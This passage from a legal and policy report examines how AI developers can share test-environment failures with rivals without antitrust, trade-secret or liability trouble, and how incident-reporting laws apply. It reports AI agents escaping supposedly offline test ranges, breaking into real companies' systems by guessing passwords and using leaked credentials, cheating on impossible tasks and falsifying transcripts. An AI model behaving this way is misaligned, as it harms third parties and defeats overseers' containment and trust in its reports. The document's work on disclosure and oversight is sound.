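| Release dates, or plans to delay a model | High | Leave them out |

Developers need to take the most care when the fault is a vendor's. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had agreed in July 2026 to stop buying from Irregular until it passed an inspection, they might have been organizing a boycott, even though each could lawfully have made that decision alone. Courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se, but the Supreme Court has limited that treatment mainly to groups with market power or control over something that others need to compete. These three companies could be such a group because they are among the largest buyers of AI evaluations.

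A good safety reason might not protect AI developers either, because competitors have misused safety standards before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipe. They packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who narrowly voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipe. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel pipe producer. The objection to plastic was about fire safety, and some voters may have believed it, but people with a commercial interest had taken over the decision.

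Anthropic's August rules for outside evaluators are a safer way to act on a shared lesson, because Anthropic set terms for testing its own models. The rules are published, so any rival can adopt them. The antitrust risk would rise if developers promised one another to hire only evaluators that accepted the rules, particularly if a small evaluator could not afford to comply.

A report on a faulty grader often needs some results as evidence, but rivals can learn from an unreleased model's scores how strong the product will be. A developer can report that the grader rejects the benchmark's own reference solution, rather than that its next model scores 91% on the benchmark. This describes the fault better and reveals nothing about the model.

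### Working safeguards

The most useful safeguard is a form that lawyers approve in advance. Schnabel and Crane complain that legal review of each exchange takes so long that busy researchers don't bother to ask. A developer could avoid this delay by letting engineers use the form to report the fault, the affected software, the check and the fix without further review. Anything about a vendor's future business or an unreleased model would go to a lawyer first. Engineers would never send prices, launch plans or customer names.

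For example, a message like this one would raise little concern:

> Our test range, supplied by Irregular, was supposed to be offline but had internet access. From inside your own range, try to reach a server you control. If you succeed, block all outgoing traffic except the connection to the model. Please tell us what you find.

A second message about the same event could cause serious trouble:

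> We are holding our next model until October because of this. If you hold yours too, and none of us pays Irregular until it passes an inspection, nobody falls behind.

In the second message, the sender discloses a launch plan, proposes that a rival delay its own model, and invites the rival to join a boycott. Describing the message as safety-related would not reduce the antitrust risk.

Live meetings need more supervision than a form, because people wander off the subject. The organizer should circulate an agenda, and an antitrust lawyer should attend and stop any discussion that strays from it. Companies should send the engineers who run evaluations and keep out anyone who sets prices or plans launches. Short minutes will help if a plaintiff later claims the group discussed something else. For an urgent warning, a developer can send the form immediately and hold the meeting the next day.

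A neutral host can receive full reports, remove scores and launch details, and pass on the rest. This reduces the antitrust risk but does not eliminate it. The landlords in the rental case had allegedly pooled their data through a software company, and the Justice Department still sued. A host offers protection only if it keeps competitive information from reaching the members.

After a warning, each company should decide for itself whether to stop a test, change a vendor or delay a model, and write down its reasons. If three developers close their networks on the same day, the record should show that each had found the same fault.

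### Does legal uncertainty deter sharing?

Schnabel and Crane believe antitrust fears are a central reason developers do not cooperate more on security. They report that employees of leading developers often say so off the record. They also quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, in-house lawyers would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Schnabel and Crane are advocates as well as analysts, since their institute advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject.

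The best evidence on the record comes from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director. He told Congress that the Forum's members had "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, in which someone trains a model on another company's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony is good evidence that lawyers restrict what the Forum's members talk about. But countering distillation could require rivals to agree on which customers to cut off, or to jointly limit new model releases, and those agreements would come much closer to an antitrust violation than a warning about a network would.

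Felstead argues more modestly that most safety collaborations might survive in court, but that the prospect of a lawsuit can still deter companies. Losing defendants pay triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal agencies approve. Felstead lists sharing incidents and near misses among the forms of cooperation that need clearer protection. He also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have used only released models in their 2025 joint tests because they feared scrutiny. That is possible, though the companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other.

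Other lawyers think existing law already allows enough cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing avenues offer more scope for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss once the companies notify the agencies. Felstead notes that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes exchanging research information. Schnabel and Crane object that formal contracts rarely suit fast-moving security work. That objection applies to an urgent call between two engineers, but the Forum's members already have a written agreement, and their lawyers could consider whether it qualifies.

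Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter can take months, which is too slow to help during an incident, but one would be worth requesting in advance for a standing exchange of test-environment faults. The 2000 letter to the electric power institute offers a precedent. The FTC also gives advisory opinions, but developers may be less eager to send it a description of their failures. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's plan to investigate AI labs emerged on September 30, 2026.

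For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance, and one asked for prompt replies to requests for business review letters. The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected comments and gave no count. If the experts think ordinary antitrust rules can handle slowed or coordinated releases, they would presumably have less difficulty with a network check.

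The 2015 act is a rough test of how much legal protection achieves. For most of the past decade, it has given companies an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information, yet the government's automated sharing program stayed small and then shrank. The program had other problems, and companies may have shared more through private centers. Still, this suggests that removing an antitrust risk doesn't by itself give a company a reason to share information, and legal caution can be a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not.

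For failure sharing, a short statement from the two agencies would probably provide most of the benefit of a new law. It could confirm that developers may share information about faults in test environments, along with checks and fixes, on the same terms as other security information. This wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, but it would give in-house lawyers something to cite.

### The Schiff and Banks bill

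On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version the same day. The sponsors' summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), emphasizes Chinese distillation of American models, but the bill's scope is considerably wider.

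**Covered risks (section 2).** The bill lists six things that AI might do or undergo, including during testing and evaluation:

- A "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) could steal, distill or weaponize it in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- It could substantially help someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
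- It could disrupt critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- It could substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, evaluate, contain or shut it down.
- It could improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the risks above.
- It could be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates one of those risks or benefits a covered nation.

A test-range fault fits best under the risk to oversight and containment, whose definition includes evaluators among the people whose control matters. How well it fits depends on the fault, as it does under the 2015 act.

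| Fault | 2015 act | Schiff and Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that agents use to escape | Covered | Covered, because the agents defeat containment |
| A range left open by mistake | Arguable | Arguable, because a person's mistake removed the containment |
| Scoring code that a model can alter | Doubtful | Probably covered if tampering seriously weakens the evaluation |
| An impossible task, or a grader that rejects correct work | Not covered | Probably not covered |

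The bill protects information "relating to" a covered risk. A developer could therefore argue that it protects a warning about the open range, because a model with unintended internet access may escape human control. This argument is reasonable, and the events of July support it. It is weaker for warnings about impossible tasks, although METR found that most of the OpenAI agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given an impossible task. Congress could settle the matter by adding "faults in the environments used to train or test artificial intelligence" to the bill's list.

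**Sharing and delays (section 3(a)).** Two or more companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they did so in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. An action could still count as "exclusively" for security if an insubstantial part of it served another purpose. A company that reported a broken benchmark mainly to improve its own ranking would not qualify.

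Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed in June to protect exchanges of information for coordinating such delays. The July text protects the agreements themselves. Six developers that wanted to suspend all their cybersecurity tests together until they had checked their networks would need this part of the bill, and would have to send the notice before they stopped. Anthropic did not need permission to halt its own tests on July 23.

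**Duties of recipients (section 3(b)).** A company that receives a warning would be protected only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. It could, for instance, limit the full report of a network fault to its testing and security staff. A small developer without such controls would be wise to set them up before joining an exchange.

**Burden of proof (section 3(c)).** The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a defendant company would have to prove its good faith and purpose. This discourages abuse, but the company might spend a long time in court before the exemption helped it, which is much of what cautious lawyers fear today.

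Section 3(d) of the bill excludes price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information from the protection for sharing. A joint refusal to buy from Irregular would therefore remain risky. Unlike the 2015 act, the bill does not expressly exclude exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. Companies that exchanged release dates would still have to prove that they did so solely for security purposes, but Congress would do better to add these exclusions to the bill.

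**Confidentiality and injunctions (sections 3(e) and 4).** The Justice Department would have to keep notices of agreed delays out of public records. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a collaboration if the companies failed to prove their defense. The government could also seek an injunction against a well-meant collaboration by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall.

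The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of who may take part. That definition excludes foreign governments, so Britain's AISI would not count as a participant. A warning to AISI raises little antitrust concern anyway, because AISI does not compete with AI developers.

The House bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action in late August. Earlier in the year, senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

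### Agreed slowdowns are a different matter

The debate grew much broader in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an intentional slowdown of AI development and for permission to coordinate it with competitors. He warned that in as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet.

An agreed slowdown is legally risky because it limits what competitors produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls output restrictions the standard example of what antitrust law seeks to prevent. A court that classified a pause as an output restriction could hold it illegal per se. A pause might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety.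 The Supreme Court rejected that defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

That decision does not put a developer at legal risk for warning rivals about a test network. The engineers had to justify a restriction on competition, and sharing a network check does not restrict competition. Rivals can release the same models, on the same dates and at the same prices, as they would have without it.

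Felstead describes a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure, pause work on similar models, and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, a plaintiff has little to object to. But if the companies sign a binding agreement, features such as verification and penalties for breaking it would make the pause credible, and they would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend, though still risky.

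US enforcers reacted coldly to the September request. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, and argued that they wanted barriers against new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Later that month a senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

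The Justice Department's earlier signals were mixed. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but also wanted companies to follow the rules on "information-sharing and collaboration". A cautious lawyer would notice the mention of information sharing, but Assefi did not single out safety warnings, and Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the division in late June.

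Critics outside government were harsher. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout accused AI companies of seeking immunity from collusion law, a regulator of their own, and relief from state laws. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable when the leading companies ask to decide together how fast their industry moves, since a slowdown could protect their position even if they sincerely fear the technology. It applies much less to sharing infrastructure failures, because a small developer that receives a network check can test its models more safely and compete better.

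Companies have reason to worry about private plaintiffs as well as federal enforcers. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, reported on September 21, which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development at the possible expense of paying subscribers. These allegations concern the pace of development, but if the case goes forward, the plaintiffs may ask for records of the companies' safety talks. If a meeting covered both network faults and a slowdown, they would have a reason to examine all of it.

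Developers should therefore hold the two conversations separately, with different people, agendas and records. On July 24, for instance, Anthropic could have told OpenAI that it had found an open test range and had stopped its own cybersecurity tests while it investigated. OpenAI could then have decided whether to stop its tests, and Anthropic would not have needed to ask it for a promise.

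## Protecting secrets and limiting legal exposure

A warning about a test network can raise no antitrust problem and still reveal a trade secret, spread a victim's data or be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Concern about lawsuits grew on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". A company lawyer who reads that will want to cut a failure report heavily. The recipient can do without most of what is cut, but a few cuts make the report useless.

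### What a report can give away

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that sends a secret to a rival under a written confidentiality agreement normally keeps this protection, but publishing the secret ends it. An open network path is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, since having one gives a developer no commercial advantage. Material shared to explain the failure is more sensitive. A transcript of a test run can reveal that an unreleased model exists, what instructions its developer gives it and how it reasons, and a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. Details of a training environment may be even more valuable to a competitor, because its tasks and rewards shape what a model learns.

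The sender can often demonstrate the fault without sharing any of this. For example, if a plain script can reach the internet from inside the range, the sender can share that script instead of a transcript.

Test questions lose their value once a model has learned the answers. A published report may end up in every developer's training data, including its author's, and a description of how to fool a grader could teach models the trick. For a public benchmark, the sender can give just the task's number, because recipients already have the text. For a private test, the sender can describe the type of fault, such as a grader that rejects any change to a file. It can also send a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the task's text. A company that holds the same task can recognize it by computing the same hash, while others learn almost nothing. The hashes won't match if the two copies differ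 by even one character. An impossible task needs less protection because its scores were already worthless, although its owner may want to repair and reuse it.

Victims' data requires the most care. When Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of a real company's production data, the transcript may have captured some of them. Sending that transcript to five rivals could spread the data further. Removing the company's name is not enough if the report still includes a web address, an exact time or the name of a malicious software package that anyone can look up. A report can convey a lot without such details. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, for example, describes the attempted attack on an open-source project during AISI's July test without naming the project.

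Contracts may require an evaluator to keep a developer's results confidential and the developer to keep the evaluator's environments confidential. Assessors often work under redaction terms as well. The simplest solution is to agree in advance that either party may disclose that a fault exists, which product it affects, how to check for it and how to fix it. A disclosure that names a vendor should describe the fault without judging the vendor. For example, logs can support the statement "Irregular's range had internet access", whereas calling Irregular careless invites a dispute and doesn't help anyone test a network.

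### Telling the maker first

The security field has a standard procedure, called coordinated disclosure, for reporting flaws in another company's software. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and agrees on a date for publication. The maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details once customers have had a chance to install it. The deadline keeps the maker from delaying indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and makers, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, allows 90, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

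The shorter deadline is the better model for a flaw that AI agents have already found and used. OpenAI's agents had already exploited Artifactory when OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on July 6. Another developer's agents might have found the same flaw if they were given the same impossible tasks and the same software.

Developers should therefore warn competitors about a flaw before the fix is ready, without explaining how to exploit it. In 2025 Project Zero began publicly naming affected products about a week after telling their makers, without giving technical details. A developer could send its peers a similar notice in confidence and advise them to put a second barrier around the product. Readers could still learn from the notice where to look for a flaw, so recipients should keep it out of documents and message channels that their own agents can read.

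### A report as evidence

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why lawyers worry about records of when a company learned of a problem. According to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), the state blames the attack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards. When a company is accused of failing to prevent something foreseeable, what it knew beforehand becomes central. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, and OpenAI has published an account of the signs its staff saw in May and June. If it had also sent rivals a warning in late May, that warning would now be dated evidence that it understood the problem.

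But keeping quiet would have protected OpenAI less than it seems. The attorney general had already served an investigative subpoena, Duball reported in October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Investigators can demand internal logs and messages whether or not the company has told a competitor about them. A shared report mainly makes the evidence easier to find and understand. A warning that led to a prompt fix would also have been useful evidence for the defense.

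Recipients take on some risk too. A developer that ignores a warning and then has the same incident will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. It is better to check for the reported failure the same day and record the result than to refuse warnings to avoid this risk, as some lawyers may prefer.

US federal courts and California's courts don't allow plaintiffs to use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. This rule exists so that companies won't hesitate to fix things. It protects the "Fix" field of a failure report better than the "Cause" field, because courts have often treated the investigation as separate from the repair. The author should therefore describe the cause as a series of events, without legal conclusions. For example, "No one tested the outgoing connections before April" is more useful to an engineer than "We negligently failed to secure the range,"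 which admits negligence without explaining what happened.

### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers employees' communications with company lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A developer can keep a lawyer's memo about an open network confidential, but telling a lawyer that the network was open doesn't make that fact privileged.

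A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a company prepares because it expects litigation. After a 2019 data breach, Capital One invoked the rule to withhold a report by the security firm Mandiant, but a federal court ordered the bank to give it to customers who were suing. The bank had already retained Mandiant for similar work before the breach, and it shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. In 2015, a court let Target withhold most of the material from an investigation of its own breach because the company had conducted it to inform its lawyers, separately from another investigation for ordinary business purposes.

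Sharing a privileged memo with a competitor usually ends the attorney-client privilege. Courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, such as codefendants, but a shared wish for safer tests probably doesn't qualify. Work-product protection is harder to lose, since a company normally loses it only by giving the material to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to obtain. A competitor could become an opponent if it sues over the same faulty vendor.

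Developers should run two investigations, as Target did. In one, engineers write a factual report that they expect outsiders to read. In the other, lawyers assess liability in a separate document that never leaves the company. A developer that runs only one investigation, under its lawyers' control, may find in the first week that it has nothing it can safely share.

### Liability when a model breaks in

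The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. It also lets victims sue in some cases, commonly when they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. If an engineer starts a test they believe is offline and the model breaks into a real company's computers, the engineer didn't intend the access. A plaintiff might argue that the model's actions count as the developer's, but Congress wrote the statute for human intruders, and it doesn't address whether a program can have the required intent.

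Negligence is a more natural claim because a plaintiff need not prove that the developer meant to break in. The plaintiff would have to show that the developer owed the victim reasonable care, failed to provide it and caused the damage. Some courts also limit negligence claims over purely financial losses, so the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing credentials may be hard to recover.

What the developer knows affects both kinds of claim. A company that finds an open path and closes it has a good defense against an accusation of recklessness, but the defense is much weaker if the company sees agents using the path and keeps the test running. A shared report written before anyone contains the problem could therefore be damaging, which is a reason to stop the test before writing the report, but not to postpone the report for weeks.

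### What investors are owed

Listed companies, including Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, also have duties under securities law. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. A test model's attack on somebody else isn't clearly covered, though it might be if the model first compromised the developer's network. An open path that no model used would almost never be material.

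A private warning to rivals creates two smaller risks. If a company assures investors that its tests are isolated but tells its peers that they were not, the private report would be strong evidence that the public statement was misleading. An engineer who hears that a rival is about to announce a damaging incident could also trade on that knowledge, so a sharing agreement should explicitly forbid such trading.

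### California's reporting duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

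The definition includes four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
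- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behavior don't count.

The required report is short, giving only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can't obtain it through a records request. After strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security, officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, a list that doesn't include other developers. From 2027 the state must produce an annual summary, but the information in it will be anonymized and combined, so it is unlikely to include a check that an engineer could run.

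Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The Opus 4.7 break-in doesn't appear to meet any of the four definitions. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the model didn't need to deceive Anthropic because it reached the company through a path that people had left open. The other test case, an open network path that no model has used, is even further from meeting them.

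The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) assessed it against the deception category in July and found each element uncertain. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on an outside company, so the exclusion for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the breach caused little financial damage and no physical injury.

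At a hearing on August 10, a state official said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Sixteen days later, METR reported that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. Catastrophic risk is still a matter of judgment, but the statute's examples include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. A developer with the same facts today would be wise to report. The duty can also cover incidents during an evaluation, contrary to Mission Local's description. The statute excludes them only from the deception category, and only when the evaluation was supposed to provoke the deception.

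Two other parts of SB 53 may bring more sandbox escapes to the state's attention. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks or face a penalty. A company that tells its rivals "we didn't carry out the isolation test our framework requires" may be admitting a violation, even if the incident was not reportable. Leaving out the missed test would make the warning much less useful, so the company's lawyers should compare the report with the framework before it goes out.

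### New York's stricter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* describes an earlier version of the bill that covered incidents providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet caused harm, so an escape like the one at OpenAI would have had a good chance of qualifying.

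The governor then negotiated changes that aligned the law with California's and signed them on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois now define a critical safety incident identically. Therefore, neither of the two test cases would trigger a report in New York.

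New York's deadline is much shorter, though, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The report contains the same four items, and IRMI notes that private parties can't sue under the act. New York's financial regulator has broad power to write rules, so a developer should check them for the exact filing procedure and how far they keep a report confidential.

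### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
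- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds the details. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the code's deadlines as 2 to 15 days depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and keep their records for at least five years. These requirements go far beyond California's and are closer to what a rival would need.

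The European definition could cover the Opus 4.7 case if the database contained personal data about people in the EU, because data protection is a fundamental right there. Whether it covers a model not yet on the market is less clear, since the act largely excludes research and testing before that point. The company whose data the model accessed may have its own duty to notify a data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The developer should therefore tell that company before spending several days deciding whether it must report anything itself. An open path that no model used isn't a serious incident, because it has harmed nobody.

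European authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) lets these authorities exchange confidential information with foreign authorities if they have a confidentiality agreement. An American regulator could therefore receive a European report, but a rival's engineers still wouldn't see it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
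| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Begins January 1, 2027 | In force |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| A test model entered a real company's system | Not reportable without far greater harm, or deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | Possibly reportable, depending on the data, the harm and the model's status |
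| An open network path that no model used | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

### Amendments and federal preemption

The summer's incidents led OpenAI and others to call for amending SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had opposed the law. In September the governor signed a different AI bill, SB 813, on organizations that independently verify AI systems. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists it as a new chapter of the Government Code, so it did not change SB 53's duty to report incidents, which is in another code. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report on implementing SB 53, still lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the state's unfinished tasks.

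Federal law could displace these state duties. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, create a duty of care for developers, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Because both are only drafts, a company can't rely on them to excuse a late report. Under SB 53, federal law already prevails where the two conflict. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, so companies could eventually file one report instead of two.

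### Should a warning to rivals count as a report?

The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to "rationally limit what they share" if sharing can itself trigger a legal duty to report. An engineer who could otherwise tell five rivals about a harmless near miss within an hour might have to wait for lawyers to decide whether telling them would require a report to the government.

Under SB 53, telling a competitor about a critical safety incident doesn't change the reporting deadline, which runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The competitor has no duty to report it, because each company is responsible only for incidents involving its own models. But a dated message can help prove when the sender discovered the incident. That could hurt a company that missed the deadline, though its own records would probably show the same date.

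Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, expect most incidents to go unreported under the current definitions, and think regulators should hear about unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone is harmed. A company often can't know whether a model was deceptive until it has investigated, so a law that requires companies to report only proven deception misses the early signs. They also observe that under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. That supports the Forum's concern about candor, but it also supports requiring every company to report, since companies would then no longer be singled out for being open.

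The danger is a shield that covers the event as well as the message. If a company could make an incident confidential just by sharing it with a forum first, the most serious failures would be the ones it had most reason to send there. Regulators would then know less than competitors. The hospital reporting law avoids a similar problem by leaving the patient's original medical record outside its protection. An AI forum could follow that example with one sentence in its agreement:

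> Sharing a report with other members neither creates nor removes a duty to report the event to an authority.

Legislators could go a little further and bar regulators from using the shared message itself to prove a violation, while still letting them use the logs, transcripts and staff testimony. This would address most of the Forum's concern while weakening oversight only slightly. The Forum is right that developers need a way to share near misses without including a regulator. Excluding regulators would be harder to justify for a break-in at a real company, even if the current thresholds allow it.

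### Clearing a report

A company can prepare most of this procedure in advance. The first five steps should take no more than a day, and a lawyer should join at the start so that legal review doesn't become a separate stage at the end.

1. Stop the affected tests and save the complete record, including anything that will later come out of the shared version.
2. Tell the victim and the vendor. If the fault is an unpatched flaw, tell the software's maker.
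3. Have a lawyer write down when the company discovered the event and check each reporting duty. New York will soon allow 72 hours, and California allows only 24 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
4. Have an engineer fill in the facts, the check and the fix on a form that lawyers have already approved. Keep legal advice in a separate document.
5. Remove victims' data, private test content, secrets about unreleased models and the method of exploiting any unfixed flaw. Check the remaining details against contracts, then send the first warning.
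6. Ask an engineer who didn't work on the incident to run the check using only the cleared report. If that engineer can't do it, the company has cut too much and should send a corrected version.

The last step matters because a lawyer who can judge what a detail might reveal usually doesn't know whether an engineer needs it. The table lists what recipients lose with each cut and what the sender can offer instead.

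| Detail removed | What the recipient loses | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's name | A quick way to tell whether its own tests are affected | The vendor contacts all its customers |
| Model's name | A reason to check other tests of the same model | A private call to anyone testing it |
| Transcript and reasoning | Evidence of what the model noticed, useful for improving monitors | A short factual description and search terms |
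| Text of a private task | The ability to reproduce the fault | A hash, or a harmless task with the same fault |
| Exact dates | A narrow range of logs to search | The month in which the fault began |
| Number of runs | A sense of how rare the event is and how good the evidence is | A rounded rate and a rounded total |
| Method of exploiting a flaw | A direct test for the flaw | The product's name and a precaution until the fix arrives |
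| Victim's name and web address | Usually little, but sometimes the best search term | The vendor searches for it, or gives it to affected customers only |

In July, the victim's domain was unusually useful for finding attacks because one of Irregular's fictional companies had the same name. Any customer that had run the scenario could have searched its logs for the domain and found an attack within minutes. Publishing the fictional name would have revealed the victim to everyone. Irregular could instead give the domain privately to the customers that had used the scenario, since they already had the name in their test files.

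## Why companies stay silent and what could change that

A developer that has prepared its forms and its lawyers can approve a warning within a day, but someone at the company still has to want to send it. In late July 2026, Google learned that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test. It told those companies but said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. The reasons it later gave did not involve antitrust law or trade secrets, so clearer rules on either would probably not have changed its decision.

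### What Google knew and when it spoke

The intrusions took place in May, during a capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular ran. Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The test was supposed to be offline, but Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the network was open and that the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two other cases, it found credentials in a public repository and used them to get into other systems. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues had led to the incidents at other labs.

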